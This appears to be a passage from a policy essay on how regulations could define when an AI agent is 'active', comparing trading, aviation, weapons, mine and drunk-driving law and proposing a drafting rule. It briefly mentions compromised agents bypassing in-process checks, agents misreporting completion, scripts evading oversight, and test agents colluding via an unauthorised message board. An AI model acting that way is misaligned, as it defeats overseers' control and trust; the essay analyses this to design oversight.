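If a rule had required Knight to monitor each algorithm only while it was sending orders, Power Peg would have counted as inactive for about nine years. The change that broke its counter and the faulty installation both happened during that time, so the rule would not have required Knight to monitor Power Peg when either occurred. (The European regulation is newer and did not apply to Knight.)

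The first warnings came at 8:01 on the morning of the failure, while Knight was processing orders for pre-market trading. An internal system e-mailed staff the error "Power Peg disabled" 97 times before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A rule based only on Power Peg's own orders would probably still have treated it as inactive, since the SEC's account of the erroneous trades concerns a different set of orders. Under the European wording, Knight's monitoring duty would have begun with the firm's first order of the day, possibly before 8:01. But that duty is to look for disorderly trading, and it is doubtful that an e-mail about a disabled function would count. The 89 minutes Knight had to fix the fault before the market opened would have been covered poorly, if at all.

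A test based on whether the system was sending orders would have worked immediately from 9:30, but by then Knight would have learned little from it, because senior staff saw the positions building up as the market opened. The account holding those positions had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no automatic alert and could not block further orders. Kill functionality would have been more useful than monitoring, but cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades, and the server would have kept sending new orders until someone cut it off.

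Knight stopped sending orders at about 10:15, so under such a test the active period would have ended then. At that point Knight still held all the unwanted positions and did not yet know what it would cost to get rid of them.

The American rule that Knight broke instead requires controls from any broker with access to the market, whether or not a particular program is trading. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before the failure. It also found that Knight lacked adequate controls to prevent the activation of disused code on servers connected to the market. A test based on access therefore covers the years in which Power Peg went unused, which makes it a better model for an AI agent that holds valid credentials between runs.

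The access rule was in force on 1 August 2012 but did not prevent Knight's loss. Knight first assessed its controls mostly by listing the ones it already had, and in later reviews it did not consider whether it needed controls for unused code. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A broad definition can make a firm responsible for dormant software, but the firm cannot control that software unless someone knows it exists.

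Knight had also tried limiting a system's hours. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate price quotes on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight's response included restricting that system to market hours. The SEC criticised the firm for reacting so narrowly. A similar restriction on Power Peg would have made no difference, because the damage happened during market hours.

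### Weapons: limits on time and area once activated

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not "activated".

That omission matters because the directive uses the word for several different things. Operators activate a weapon system, but they also need clear procedures to activate and deactivate its individual functions. In some homing missiles, the seeker that finds the target activates only after launch. Such a missile could therefore count as active once the crew switches it on, once they fire it or once the seeker starts searching. For the housing association's agent, the equivalent moments would be when someone sets up the inbox watcher, when an email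 arrives and when the agent first uses a tool. If a drafter writes "once activated" without specifying which moment, whoever applies the rule has to choose.

The directive is more specific about when the period ends. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator, and within other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the original policy limited only time and that the 2023 version added the geographic limit.

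The addition makes sense for anything that moves. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can cover 50 kilometres in half an hour, so it is hard to predict who might be in its path from a 30-minute limit alone. An AI agent has no comparable location, but the number of accounts and systems it can reach matters in much the same way. In an hour, an agent with access to payroll could affect more people than one working in a test folder.

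The directive gives no figures for time or area, which depend on the commander's intentions. This is sensible for a policy that covers everything from missiles to ship defences, but an outsider cannot check whether a weapon stayed within its limits unless someone wrote them down beforehand. The limits also apply to engagements, and a weapon can be active for much longer than an engagement lasts. A system that guards a base against incoming rockets may stay switched on for weeks and fire for a few seconds. Scharre adds that the required assurance weakened in 2023, when "provide sufficient confidence" replaced "ensure".

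Other duties apply before anyone activates the weapon. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as certain supervised defensive systems. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from the approved ones. Under the testing rules, each new or revised operating state gets its own tests, as the Pentagon's testing office directs, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again. This approach could work well for agents, because testing an agent only while it is executing reveals little about how it resumes after a long wait.

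The directive does not apply to mines or cyberspace capabilities, so a military AI agent that breaks into computers falls outside it even if it picks its own targets.

The Pentagon was revising its autonomous weapons policy in 2026. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote that a presidential memorandum of 5 June directed the update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported a 90-day deadline, which would have expired in early September if counted from the memorandum. A new version may have replaced the 2023 wording, so it is worth checking before relying on it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions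 instead of starting again.

### Mines: activity that ends by design

A mine stays active with nobody in charge of it, and after a battle there may be no practical way to send it a stop command. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon, therefore requires some mines to become inactive on their own. The strictest time limits apply to anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, such as by artillery or aircraft.

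Such a mine needs two mechanisms. The first destroys the mine, and at least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid. The second is a backup called self-deactivation, in which a component the mine needs to work, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly. Together, the mechanisms must ensure that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days.

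Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, and they only just meet the standard. After 30 days, 1,000 of them have failed to destroy themselves. By day 120, the backup has disabled 990 of those, and ten still work. The backup has to disable 99% of the mines that fail to self-destruct, which is hard if the same defect or cold weather can affect both mechanisms. The 990 disabled mines still contain explosives, and a farmer who finds one has no safe way to tell it from the ten that still work.

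Anti-personnel mines laid by hand may lack these mechanisms only if the army that lays them keeps them in a marked, fenced area monitored by soldiers and clears them before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over responsibility. For anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible" and sets no time limit. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines altogether under a separate 1997 treaty.

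Automatic expiry is attractive for AI agents because it works even if everyone has forgotten about the agent, and credentials that expire by themselves are the closest equivalent. The protocol also states an acceptable failure rate for ending the activity and the date by which it must be met, which the definitions for drones, trading and autonomous weapons do not. An organisation with 10,000 agents could do the same, and would then have to decide whether it could tolerate ten agents with working access after the deadline.

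### The boundaries compared

| Field | Opening event | Closing event | Attached duty | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manned aircraft, Annex 13 | First person boards intending to fly | Last such person disembarks | Investigate accidents | Never opens if nobody boards |
| Unmanned aircraft, Annex 13 | Aircraft is ready to move for flight | Aircraft is at rest after the flight, with main propulsion off | Investigate accidents | "Ready" may leave no record; later battery fires fall outside |
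| Drones, US remote identification | Takeoff | Shutdown | Broadcast identification; land if the broadcast fails | No broadcast required while the drone is on the ground before takeoff |
| Trading, EU monitoring | Firm starts sending orders | Firm stops sending orders | Watch for disorderly trading in real time | Disused code that can still run; positions left after sending stops |
| Trading, EU kill functionality | Firm submits an order | Exchange executes the order, or the firm cancels it | Be able to cancel at once | Completed trades stand |
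| Trading, US market access | Broker has market access | Access ends | Maintain controls against erroneous orders | Broker may not know what code is on its servers |
| Autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 | Activation, which the glossary leaves undefined | Engagement ends within the intended time and area, or the weapon breaks off or obtains operator input | Keep engagements within the commander's and operator's intentions | No figures; a weapon can stay active between engagements |
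| Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, Amended Protocol II | Mine is laid | Self-destruction within 30 days, or self-deactivation by day 120 | Build mines that meet the permitted failure rates | Up to one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days |

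## Choosing the events that open and close an agent's active period

An event-based definition fixes an agent's active period by two observable events, one that opens it and one that closes it. For a drone, the choice of opening event was between takeoff and readiness to move. For an AI agent, at least five events are plausible at each end. Most of them happen inside software that the deployer controls, so it matters a good deal who else could confirm them.

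### The opening event

The candidates appear here in the order in which they would usually occur.

| Opening event | What the period then includes | What it leaves out | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone issues the agent a credential | All the time in which the agent could use the account | Work through a user's own login, or through tools that need no login | Whoever administers the accounts |
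| A trigger arrives | The whole run, even one that fails at once | The earlier act of setting up the trigger | The deployer, through its harness, scheduler or mail server |
| First model call | All the model's computation | Runs that fail before they reach the model | The deployer and the model's supplier |
| First tool call | Everything the agent reads or does through tools | The text the model first received and the plan it made | The deployer and the tool's operator |
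| First action that changes an outside system | Orders, payments, messages and edits | Everything the agent read beforehand | The deployer and that system's owner |

If the active period opens with the agent's first outside change, an outsider is more likely to have a record of the opening event. The parts supplier knows when the housing association's agent ordered a pump, but only the association knows when its inbox watcher noticed the tenant's email. However, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that reading a database is innocuous by itself, while a read followed by an email to an outsider may be a leak. If the period opened with the email, the log would lack the read that made the email a problem. The drafter would also have to define "change" so that it is clear whether a web search counts, since a search alters nothing on the search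 company's side in any ordinary sense, but its terms may contain a tenant's name.

Opening the period at the first model call has the advantage that two companies see the call, but the supplier often can't tell that it is the first of a run. Opening the period when someone issues a credential makes sense for duties about the credential itself, but for any other duty, the agent would count as active for months.

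For most duties that concern a run, the best event to open the active period is the arrival of the trigger. Some runs have no recorded trigger, and for those the period can open at the earliest recorded event.

Events other than instructions must also be able to open the active period. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about assistants that stay on all day, Dias Ferreira (2026) counts a message as an instruction only if it comes from an authorised source, tells the agent to act and calls for action now. In one of his examples, an assistant hears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday, and hears the user agree. Nobody has told the assistant to do anything, but it schedules preparation time and drafts a skeleton of the report. If only a user's instruction could open the period, this work would fall outside it.

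### The closing event

| Closing event | What the period then includes | What it leaves out | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last model call | All the model's computation | Tool jobs that are still running | The deployer and the model's supplier, in hindsight |
| Agent reports the task complete | Work up to the report | Anything the agent overlooked or did not mention | Whoever receives the report |
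| Inactivity timeout | The run and a stretch of silence after it | Work that produces no visible activity | Whoever operates the platform |
| Credential expires | All the time the agent had access | Effects it had already issued, and work with other credentials | Whoever administers the accounts |
| Last pending effect completes | Nearly everything the agent set going | Consequences that come later still | The owner of the outside system |

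Nobody can identify the last model call until enough time has passed without another one, so in practice it needs a timeout as well.

An agent's own report that it has finished is easy to collect and usually right, but it is weak evidence of completion. By default, the model determines when to stop. In Anthropic's agent software, for example, a loop without limits runs until Claude finishes on its own. If the report closed the active period, the model would also determine when the duties attached to that period ended.

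The report can also be wrong without any fault in the model. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on managed infrastructure, a session becomes "idle" when the agent has finished its current task and is waiting for input, according to Anthropic's *Session event stream*. But Anthropic's *Session operations* adds that a session can be idle while a workflow run, a separate piece of work within it, is still open, so "idle alone doesn't mean that the work is done". Another version of that page lacks this warning, and a deployer who relied on it might well have closed active periods too early. The reason recorded for an idle session can also be ambiguous, because Anthropic uses the same code, "end_turn", whether the agent finished its turn or the user interrupted it.

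The agent platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar weak point. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* explains that the platform tracks requests and commands itself but detects background tasks only if the agent's code answers status checks with "HealthyBusy". If a developer forgets to code this response, the agent looks idle while it runs background tasks.

A compromised agent is a more serious concern. Kaptein and colleagues note that if checks run inside an agent's own process, nobody can audit them independently of the agent, and that an agent able to write code could, in principle, bypass them. The agent's report still belongs in the log, as a record of what it claimed and when.

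An inactivity timeout ends an agent's active period after the agent has been idle for a set time. AWS's *LifecycleConfiguration* lets the customer set that time to anything from one minute to eight hours, with a default of 15 minutes. A separate setting in AWS's *SessionConfig* determines how long a session must be inactive before it counts as complete for evaluation, from one minute to a full day. If a duty lasts "until the session ends", the deployer could therefore choose when it ends by changing a setting.

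A rule that uses a timeout should set a minimum length and say what interrupts the silence. A running tool job should interrupt it, and so should an unanswered request for approval. The rule should also say whether the period closes when the silence began or when the timeout ran out. If an agent takes its last step at 10:00 and the timeout is 15 minutes, it hardly matters for a log whether the period closes at 10:00 or 10:15. But a duty to keep someone available ought to cover those 15 minutes, because nobody could be sure during them that the agent had finished.

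Credential expiry doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it may come in the middle of a run or months after one.

Ending the active period when the last pending effect is complete tracks harm most closely, but it is the hardest option to administer. The pump order might be complete when the supplier ships it, when the plumber receives it or when the association pays. A drafter who chooses this option needs to list the effects that count, define when each one is complete and set a maximum wait.

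A workable default is to close a run once the harness has recorded the end of the agent's loop and every tool job the run started has stopped. A short extension of the active period can cover pending effects. For effects that take longer, the duty to cancel them can have its own period, much as European trading firms must be able to cancel orders after they stop sending new ones.

### The active period as a formula

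A run may launch sub-agents that start later and finish later than it does, so the definition has to combine several intervals:

A = ⋃ [aᵢ, bᵢ + d], for every i in R

- R is the set containing the run and every sub-agent it started, including sub-agents that other sub-agents started. The letter i stands for any one member of R.
- aᵢ is the time of that member's opening event. For a sub-agent, this is its launch.
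- bᵢ is the time of its closing event.
- d is the tail, the extra time during which the duty continues. It can be zero.
- The square brackets mean every moment from the first time to the second. The symbol ⋃ means the union of the intervals, so a moment belongs to the active period A if it falls within at least one of them.

Suppose an agent runs from 10:00 to 10:30. At 10:20 it launches a sub-agent, which works until 11:00. With a ten-minute tail after each run, the two intervals are 10:00 to 10:40 and 10:20 to 11:10. Their union is 10:00 to 11:10, or 70 minutes. Adding the two durations would give 40 + 50 = 90 minutes, because the 20 minutes from 10:20 to 10:40 would count twice.

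The error grows with the number of sub-agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a lead agent that investigates a problem while sub-agents go through the deployment history, error logs, metrics and support tickets in parallel. If four sub-agents all work for the same hour, their durations add up to four hours. That total is useful for measuring workload, but it can't show whether a duty applied at 10:25.

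A union of intervals may have gaps. If the run had instead scheduled its sub-agent to start at 10:50, the duty would lapse between 10:40 and 10:50. A 20-minute tail would close that gap, but people would spend more time performing the duty while nothing was happening. The American look-back for car crashes is in effect a 30-second tail.

Sometimes bᵢ has no value because nobody recorded the end. On Anthropic's service, a customer can sometimes delete a session while one of its workflow runs is still open, and no event then records the end of that run. The safest rule is to treat an interval as open until the deployer can show that the work has ended, which also gives the deployer a reason to record endings.

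### Wake-ups that find nothing to do

Suppose the housing association's agent checks a repairs queue every five minutes. If it counts as active for ten minutes after each check, the active periods overlap and the agent is active around the clock, even on a day when no repairs come in.

Dias Ferreira's theory separates such checks from behaviour that the agent initiates. At each check the agent scores how ready each relevant standing commitment is to be acted on and compares the score with a threshold. The threshold generally rises when acting would be risky or intrusive and falls in an emergency. If a score exceeds the threshold, an "episode" begins, and whatever the agent then does without an instruction is proactive. Otherwise no episode begins, but the agent keeps observing and updating its memory. A timer wired directly to an action instead fixes in advance whether and when the agent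 acts, and Dias Ferreira calls the result triggered behaviour.

An episode may also consist of a deliberate decision to do nothing. From outside, this looks the same as a check that never reached the threshold, unless the record includes the comparison with the threshold.

The distinction is useful for drafting, but the readiness score is not. The agent computes the score itself, the paper reports no experiments, and Dias Ferreira acknowledges that hostile content could lower the threshold by inflating the apparent urgency. A rule can instead use the harness's record. A wake-up could count as empty if the harness recorded no tool calls other than listed read-only checks, no change to memory and no new sub-agent. An empty wake-up would get a one-line log entry and no tail.

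The memory condition is there because information an agent stores during one check can affect a later run, so the log should show when that information came in. An agent built on Dias Ferreira's model would fail this condition at many of its checks, because it keeps learning from what it observes even when it does not act.

### Pauses, crashes and long waits

Kaptein and colleagues treat a person's approval as a step in a run, which implies that the run continues while the request is open. Commercial records often treat the same wait as inactivity. An Anthropic session waiting for someone to confirm a tool call is "idle", and a pricing guide from the software company Verdent says idle sessions incur no runtime charge, so there would be no such charge for the wait if the housing manager is in meetings from noon until three. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, the service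 also reports "active time". A deployer should check how Anthropic calculates this figure before using it as evidence of a legal active period.

The same service does keep the records needed for such a rule. When a session pauses for approval, the idle event includes the reason, and Anthropic records the later "allow" or "deny" as an event that refers to the tool call. With both records, a drafter can keep the run open during the wait but suspend a particular duty, such as watching a screen. That duty should resume when the person approves rather than at the next model call, because the approved action may already have taken effect by then.

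A spending limit can also pause a run. On Anthropic's service, a run that has stopped at its limit resumes automatically once someone removes the limit or raises it above what the session has already spent. A finance clerk who adjusts budgets could therefore restart an agent without knowing it, so the definition should treat that change as an event that opens an active period.

When an agent crashes and restarts, its log may show a start, a gap and another start. Kaptein and colleagues assume that every run ends in success or failure, and they count termination by a person or a control system as failure. A crashed run that will restart automatically has reached neither, so its active period should stay open through the gap. If an operator has disabled the restart, the crash can close the period.

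The drafter can't rely on a platform's session length to limit the active period. A "stopped" AWS session becomes active again at the next call, on fresh computing capacity and with up to another eight hours to run. Tarre (2026), in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, describes a newer option that lets teams suspend and restart sessions, which can last up to 14 days.

An agent that is waiting for another system may check for the answer every minute, or it may end its process and leave a trigger for the reply. Legal duties should not depend on that engineering choice, so the run should count as open in both cases if the reply will restart the same task. A supplier's quote that takes three weeks would then keep the run open for three weeks. There would be little to log in that time, but requiring someone to watch the run throughout would be absurd. The rule can suspend the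 duty to watch until the reply arrives and set a maximum wait, after which the deployer has to end the run or record why it should stay open.

### Start and end marks in existing software

Much of the software that runs agents already records starts and ends, and a deployer would naturally want to reuse those records, but the status names in them should be read carefully. Here is how some platforms' statuses correspond to the four states of executing, waiting, dormant and stopped.

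| Platform and status | Meaning on the platform | Corresponding state |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: idle | Waiting for input or a tool confirmation; a workflow run may still be open | Waiting or dormant, and sometimes executing |
| Anthropic: rescheduling | Retrying automatically after a temporary error | Waiting |
| Anthropic: terminated | An unrecoverable error ended the session, or someone archived it | Often dormant, since the agent can have other sessions |
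| AWS: idle | No request or reported background task in progress | Waiting or dormant, or executing if the code fails to report its work |
| AWS: stopped | The platform has shut down the session's computing capacity | Dormant, because the next call restarts it |

None of these statuses matches "stopped" in the strict sense, which also requires that no credential is valid and no effect is pending.

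The workflow engine Apache Airflow, which schedules and tracks jobs with many steps, can send batches of requests to Anthropic's models. In its *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic*, a batch counts as in progress until its status is "ended", even if someone has asked to cancel it. A request to stop is worth recording, but a legal definition should likewise close the active period only when the work has ended.

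OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that programs keep of their own operations. Its basic unit is the span, which records the start and end of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent and for invoking one, and uses "execute_tool" as the name for running a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model. These spans could mark the start of a run (though perhaps slightly after its trigger), the first and last model calls, and the first tool call. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, developers can already export the records of its agent software through OpenTelemetry.

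These spans would serve well as evidence, but a rule should not adopt them as its definition. The agent conventions still have the status "Development", and most of their wording is "should" rather than "must". Greptime (2026), a software company, lists changes to the AI conventions in each release from 1.37 to 1.41, the last of which split the span for invoking an agent in two. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that in June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August. A rule worded "from the start of the invoke_agent span" might soon refer to something that had changed.

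The records may also be incomplete. The conventions require an agent's identifier only "if applicable" and a conversation's identifier only "when available", so an inspector might be unable to tell two copies of an agent apart. They also list the attributes that matter for sampling, the common practice of keeping only some records to save storage. Sampled records are good enough for finding slow software, but if a deployer keeps only one start in ten, nobody can reliably establish whether a duty applied at a particular time.

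A rule can avoid most of these problems by describing its events in ordinary words and requiring the deployer to write down which technical record corresponds to each event. It should also require the deployer to log every event that opens or closes a period, not just a sample.

### How a deployer could shorten the period on paper

Suppose a rule requires someone to be on call for any run that lasts more than 30 minutes. A deployer could end every run after 25 minutes, save the agent's notes and start another. It might do this without intending to avoid the rule, since saving and restarting is ordinary engineering. On AWS, the customer's application supplies the session identifier, so a new identifier every 25 minutes would make one long job look like several unrelated ones.

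Limits on the number of steps have the same weakness. Kaptein and colleagues give an example policy in which a run's risk score increases with each step and reaches its maximum at a configured limit. The score covers only the current run, so with a limit of 100 steps, a 300-step job would pass if it were split into five runs of 60. To prevent this, the count would have to carry over between runs, for example in the shared record that Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping across all of an organisation's agents.

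Drafters can address this by applying such limits to all runs on the same task combined. They also need a rule for the time between runs, which can count as active when the later run loads the earlier one's saved state and starts soon after it. A deployer could wait long enough that the gap didn't count, but the job would take longer and the limits would still apply to the combined runs.

Moving work to a sub-agent can also shorten the period. If a duty covers only the main agent, that agent can launch a sub-agent and finish within seconds. The set R in the formula prevents this if the rule defines a sub-agent by what started it, regardless of its label in the harness.

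It is harder to decide how far R should reach. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution in which an advisory agent has seen confidential data about a pending deal and delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, and only a record that covers both shows the problem, which favors a wide definition. But the housing agent's order may start an agent that belongs to the parts supplier, and the association can hardly log or stop another company's software. A reasonable limit is to include only runs that the deployer controls or that use its credentials.

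An agent that can write code could also get around the definition by writing a script that sends emails on a schedule without a model or harness. Such a script should count as a tool job until it ends.

A definition for the housing association that deals with all of this might read as follows. The numbers are only examples.

1. A run opens when its trigger arrives, or at its earliest recorded event if there is no record of the trigger.
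2. A run closes when the harness records the end of its loop and no tool job, script or other process that the run started is still working. The agent's own statement that it has finished does not close a run.
3. A run stays open while it waits for an approval, a budget, a restart or another system. After 24 hours of waiting, the deployer must end the run or record a reason for keeping it open.
4. The active period covers the run, every sub-agent it started under the deployer's credentials or control, and the ten minutes after each of them closes. An empty wake-up has no such extension.
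5. Limits on length or number of steps apply to all runs on the same task together. If a run loads the saved state of an earlier one and starts within 30 minutes of its end, the time between them counts as active.
6. A run with no recorded close counts as open until the deployer shows that it has ended.

Under item 5, an agent that reloads its notes for each email and receives one every 20 minutes will count as active all day. That is probably right for a duty to keep someone on call, because another run will always start soon. If a drafter finds it excessive for some other duty, shortening the 30 minutes for that duty would be better than leaving the item out.

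## Deciding by risk when a dormant or waiting agent counts as active

Under the example definition for the housing association, the repair agent is inactive at three in the morning if its last run closed the evening before. But its credentials still work, and one email would start it. Under a risk-based definition, the agent could count as active at that hour, because the test is what it could do and how much harm that could cause, whether or not anything is running. The same test would have covered Knight Capital's disused trading code during the years when it sent no orders.

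### Asleep in a parked car

Many American states make it an offence to be in control of a vehicle while drunk, even without driving it. The usual phrase is "actual physical control". Courts therefore have to decide whether someone asleep in a parked car is in control of it, which is much like deciding whether a dormant agent is active.

One night in June 2007, police in Minnesota found Daryl Fleck asleep in the driver's seat of his car, parked in his own space at his apartment building. The door was open, the car was cold and the keys were in the console between the seats. His blood alcohol was 0.18, more than twice the limit. The officers concluded that he had not driven recently, and when one of them tried the keys shortly before the trial, the car would not start. A jury convicted him anyway. He had at least three earlier drink-driving incidents, and the court sentenced him to four years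 in prison.

Writing for Minnesota's supreme court, Page (2010) upheld the conviction in *State of Minnesota vs. Daryl Fleck*. In Minnesota, a person is in physical control of a vehicle if he has the means to start it moving and is close to its controls. Courts weigh where the person and the keys were, whether the person had been a passenger, who owned the car and whether it worked. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person meant to drive. Page says the rule is broad to deter drunk people from getting into cars except as passengers, and to let police arrest a drunk driver "before he strikes".

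Less than five months later, New Mexico's supreme court reached the opposite result on very similar facts. Mark Sims was asleep or passed out behind the wheel in a commercial car park, with his keys on the passenger seat. The lower courts had convicted him because he could have woken up, reached for the keys and driven away. *State v. Sims* (Chávez, 2010) rejected this as speculation and dismissed the charge. The state had to prove that Sims was controlling the vehicle, not just that he could control it, and that he intended to drive.

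Chávez also explained how the law had become so broad. In 1986 the court applied "actual physical control" to a man whose car stood in the middle of a street with its engine running, and who had obviously just driven it there. Later courts applied the phrase to people who might drive in the future. Anyone who drafts a rule for agents could make the same mistake by confusing evidence that an agent has been working with evidence that it might start.

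The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Actual physical control; defined* (2025), the current jury instruction, lists fourteen factors for deciding whether a person was using a car as "stationary shelter" or posed a real threat by controlling it while drunk. They include whether the engine was running, where the key was, whether the person was awake, where the car had stopped, the weather, and whether the heater was on. The jury may consider other factors, and none has a fixed weight.

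The main objection to the broad rule is that it punishes people for merely being able to act. In *Atkinson v. State* (Chasanow, 1993), Maryland's highest court reversed the conviction of a man asleep on the hard shoulder with his key in the ignition and the engine off. The opinion borrows a dissenting judge's description of the broad rule as a new crime, "Parked While Intoxicated". It also quotes an Illinois court's worry that if sleeping in the car is as criminal as driving it, a drunk person outside a closed bar may as well try to get home quickly.

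Maryland courts instead look for present or imminent control. Perhaps the strongest sign is that the person started the engine or tried to, according to a passage quoted in a later Maryland opinion. But the test can also apply to someone whose engine is off. In *Dwight Dukes v. State of Maryland*, Hollander found control where the car stood in a turning lane with its lights on, since few people would choose that spot for shelter.

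An AI agent's credentials correspond to a driver's keys. Intent to drive has no good equivalent, but an armed trigger supplies much of what was missing in Sims's case. The association has set up the repair agent to start again whenever an email arrives, so nobody has to speculate about whether it will. In that respect, the case for counting a dormant agent as active is stronger than the case for convicting a sleeping driver.

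How broadly to define "active" depends on the consequences, as with the American crash window. Fleck went to prison, whereas a deployer whose dormant agent counts as active may only have to keep a list of the agent's credentials. A drafter could reasonably use something like Minnesota's rule for a preventive duty that is easy to meet, and something like New Mexico's for a punishment.

### Osogami's limit on the number of actions

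Osogami proposes measuring existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe, by the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Developers can make an agent unable to take obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action is then harmless under normal conditions, and a few together are probably not much worse. But a sequence of thousands or millions of actions that the agent has chosen to reach a goal could still cause a disaster.

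The formal version starts from a standard model of decision-making. Let s₀ be the state of the world before the agent acts, a₀ its first action, s₁ the state that follows, and so on. The probability of each new state depends on the previous state and the action taken there:

p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Someone who knew s₀ could apply this step by step to work out how likely a sequence of actions was to end in an unacceptable state. Nobody can observe enough of the world to do that, so Osogami drops the states and judges only the sequence of actions (a₀, a₁, …, a_T₋₁), where T is the number of actions. The sequence must be acceptable from any starting state that would normally occur without the agent.

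He calls a sequence acceptable if it carries low existential risk and strongly acceptable if the risk is very low. The rule for setting the limit is then:

*If there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, every sequence of T actions is acceptable.*

Suppose agents have long worked in sequences of up to 1,000 actions without any sign of danger. The limit then rises to 1,001. If experience at that length is good enough for it to count as strongly acceptable, the limit rises to 1,002.

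An appendix to the paper generalises the rule so that it need not depend on length:

Z̄₀ = { z : d(z, z₀) ≤ ε for some z₀ in Z₀ }

- Z₀ is the set of sequences that experience has shown to be strongly acceptable.
- d is a measure of how different two sequences are.
- ε is the largest difference that regulators will tolerate.
- Z̄₀ is the resulting set of permitted sequences, and z is any one of them.

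Governments would choose Z₀, d and ε. In the example above, d is the difference in length and ε is 1. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the risks of two sequences differ by no more than the distance between them, so a sequence close to a very safe one can't be dangerous.

That assumption fits badly with using length as the distance. If two sequences each have 100 actions, the distance between them is zero, so under the assumption they must carry the same risk, even if one reads 100 weather reports and the other copies a company's customer records to a stranger. Evidence about a given length would have to cover every sequence of that length, and there are too many to test. An agent with 20 possible actions can form about ten trillion sequences of ten actions.

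The limit is therefore stricter on a long harmless sequence than on a short dangerous one. It would stop an agent at its 1,001st file check but let another delete a database in three steps. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct proxy for risk and argues only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length. He suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software, and not the agent's internal reasoning. This makes the count more sensible, but an order for a thousand pumps would still count the same as an order for one.

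The paper is vague about what resets the count. An agent that reaches its limit may consult a person and continue under careful supervision, and whoever files for approval has to explain how the length is measured. If any human input resets the count, the housing manager could reset it by approving a plumber's quote without looking at the agent's previous 80 actions. It would be safer to reset the count only when a person has reviewed everything since the last reset and had a real chance to stop the agent. As with other limits on steps, starting a new run on the same task should not reset the count.

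For agents that work together, Osogami replaces the sequence with a graph of all their actions and limits the graph's total size. If the limit is 100 and three sub-agents take 40 actions each towards one goal, each sub-agent is within the limit but the group's total of 120 exceeds it. Every action counts towards this total, even when agents act at the same time, whereas overlapping time should count only once in an active period. A central controller can keep the tally, but agents without one would have to tell each other what they had done. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate without knowing it. Separate tallies would not have captured what OpenAI's test agents did together over their unauthorised message board.

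Developers or deployers would file with a regulator the actions the agent may take, the limit on the number of actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit. A count kept by the harness would be more trustworthy, because an agent's own count, like its report that it has finished, is weak evidence.

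A dormant agent takes no actions, so the rule's count gives little direct information about it. The limit is more informative because, even while two agents are dormant, one that may take 1,000 actions after its next trigger can do more by morning than one that must stop after five.

### Grading by autonomy, agency or purpose

Other proposals sort agents by their characteristics or purpose. Most address who should be liable or which products need testing, so they must be adapted to help decide when an agent is active.

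Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, defines five levels of autonomy based on how broad the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and whether it works in a closed system or on the open web. The brief borrows the idea of being "in charge" from the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, and would leave most liability with users at levels 1 to 3 and move it towards developers at levels 4 and 5.

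As with vehicles, an agent's autonomy level alone can't determine when an active period starts or ends, but it helps to ask who decides when the agent acts. If only a person can start it, a dormant agent is fairly safe. If a schedule or the agent itself can start it, much less prevents a dormant agent from causing harm. Interface acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the levels, and warns that users might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if less control simply meant less liability.

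Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject the idea of a scale. They argue that an agent differs from other software in structure, because it has a loop and tools. On their view, a huge model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one in a loop with permission to change a database has a lot. They are right that permissions matter more than how advanced the model is. But permissions also come in degrees. For example, one agent may be able to write to a test folder while another can write to payroll.

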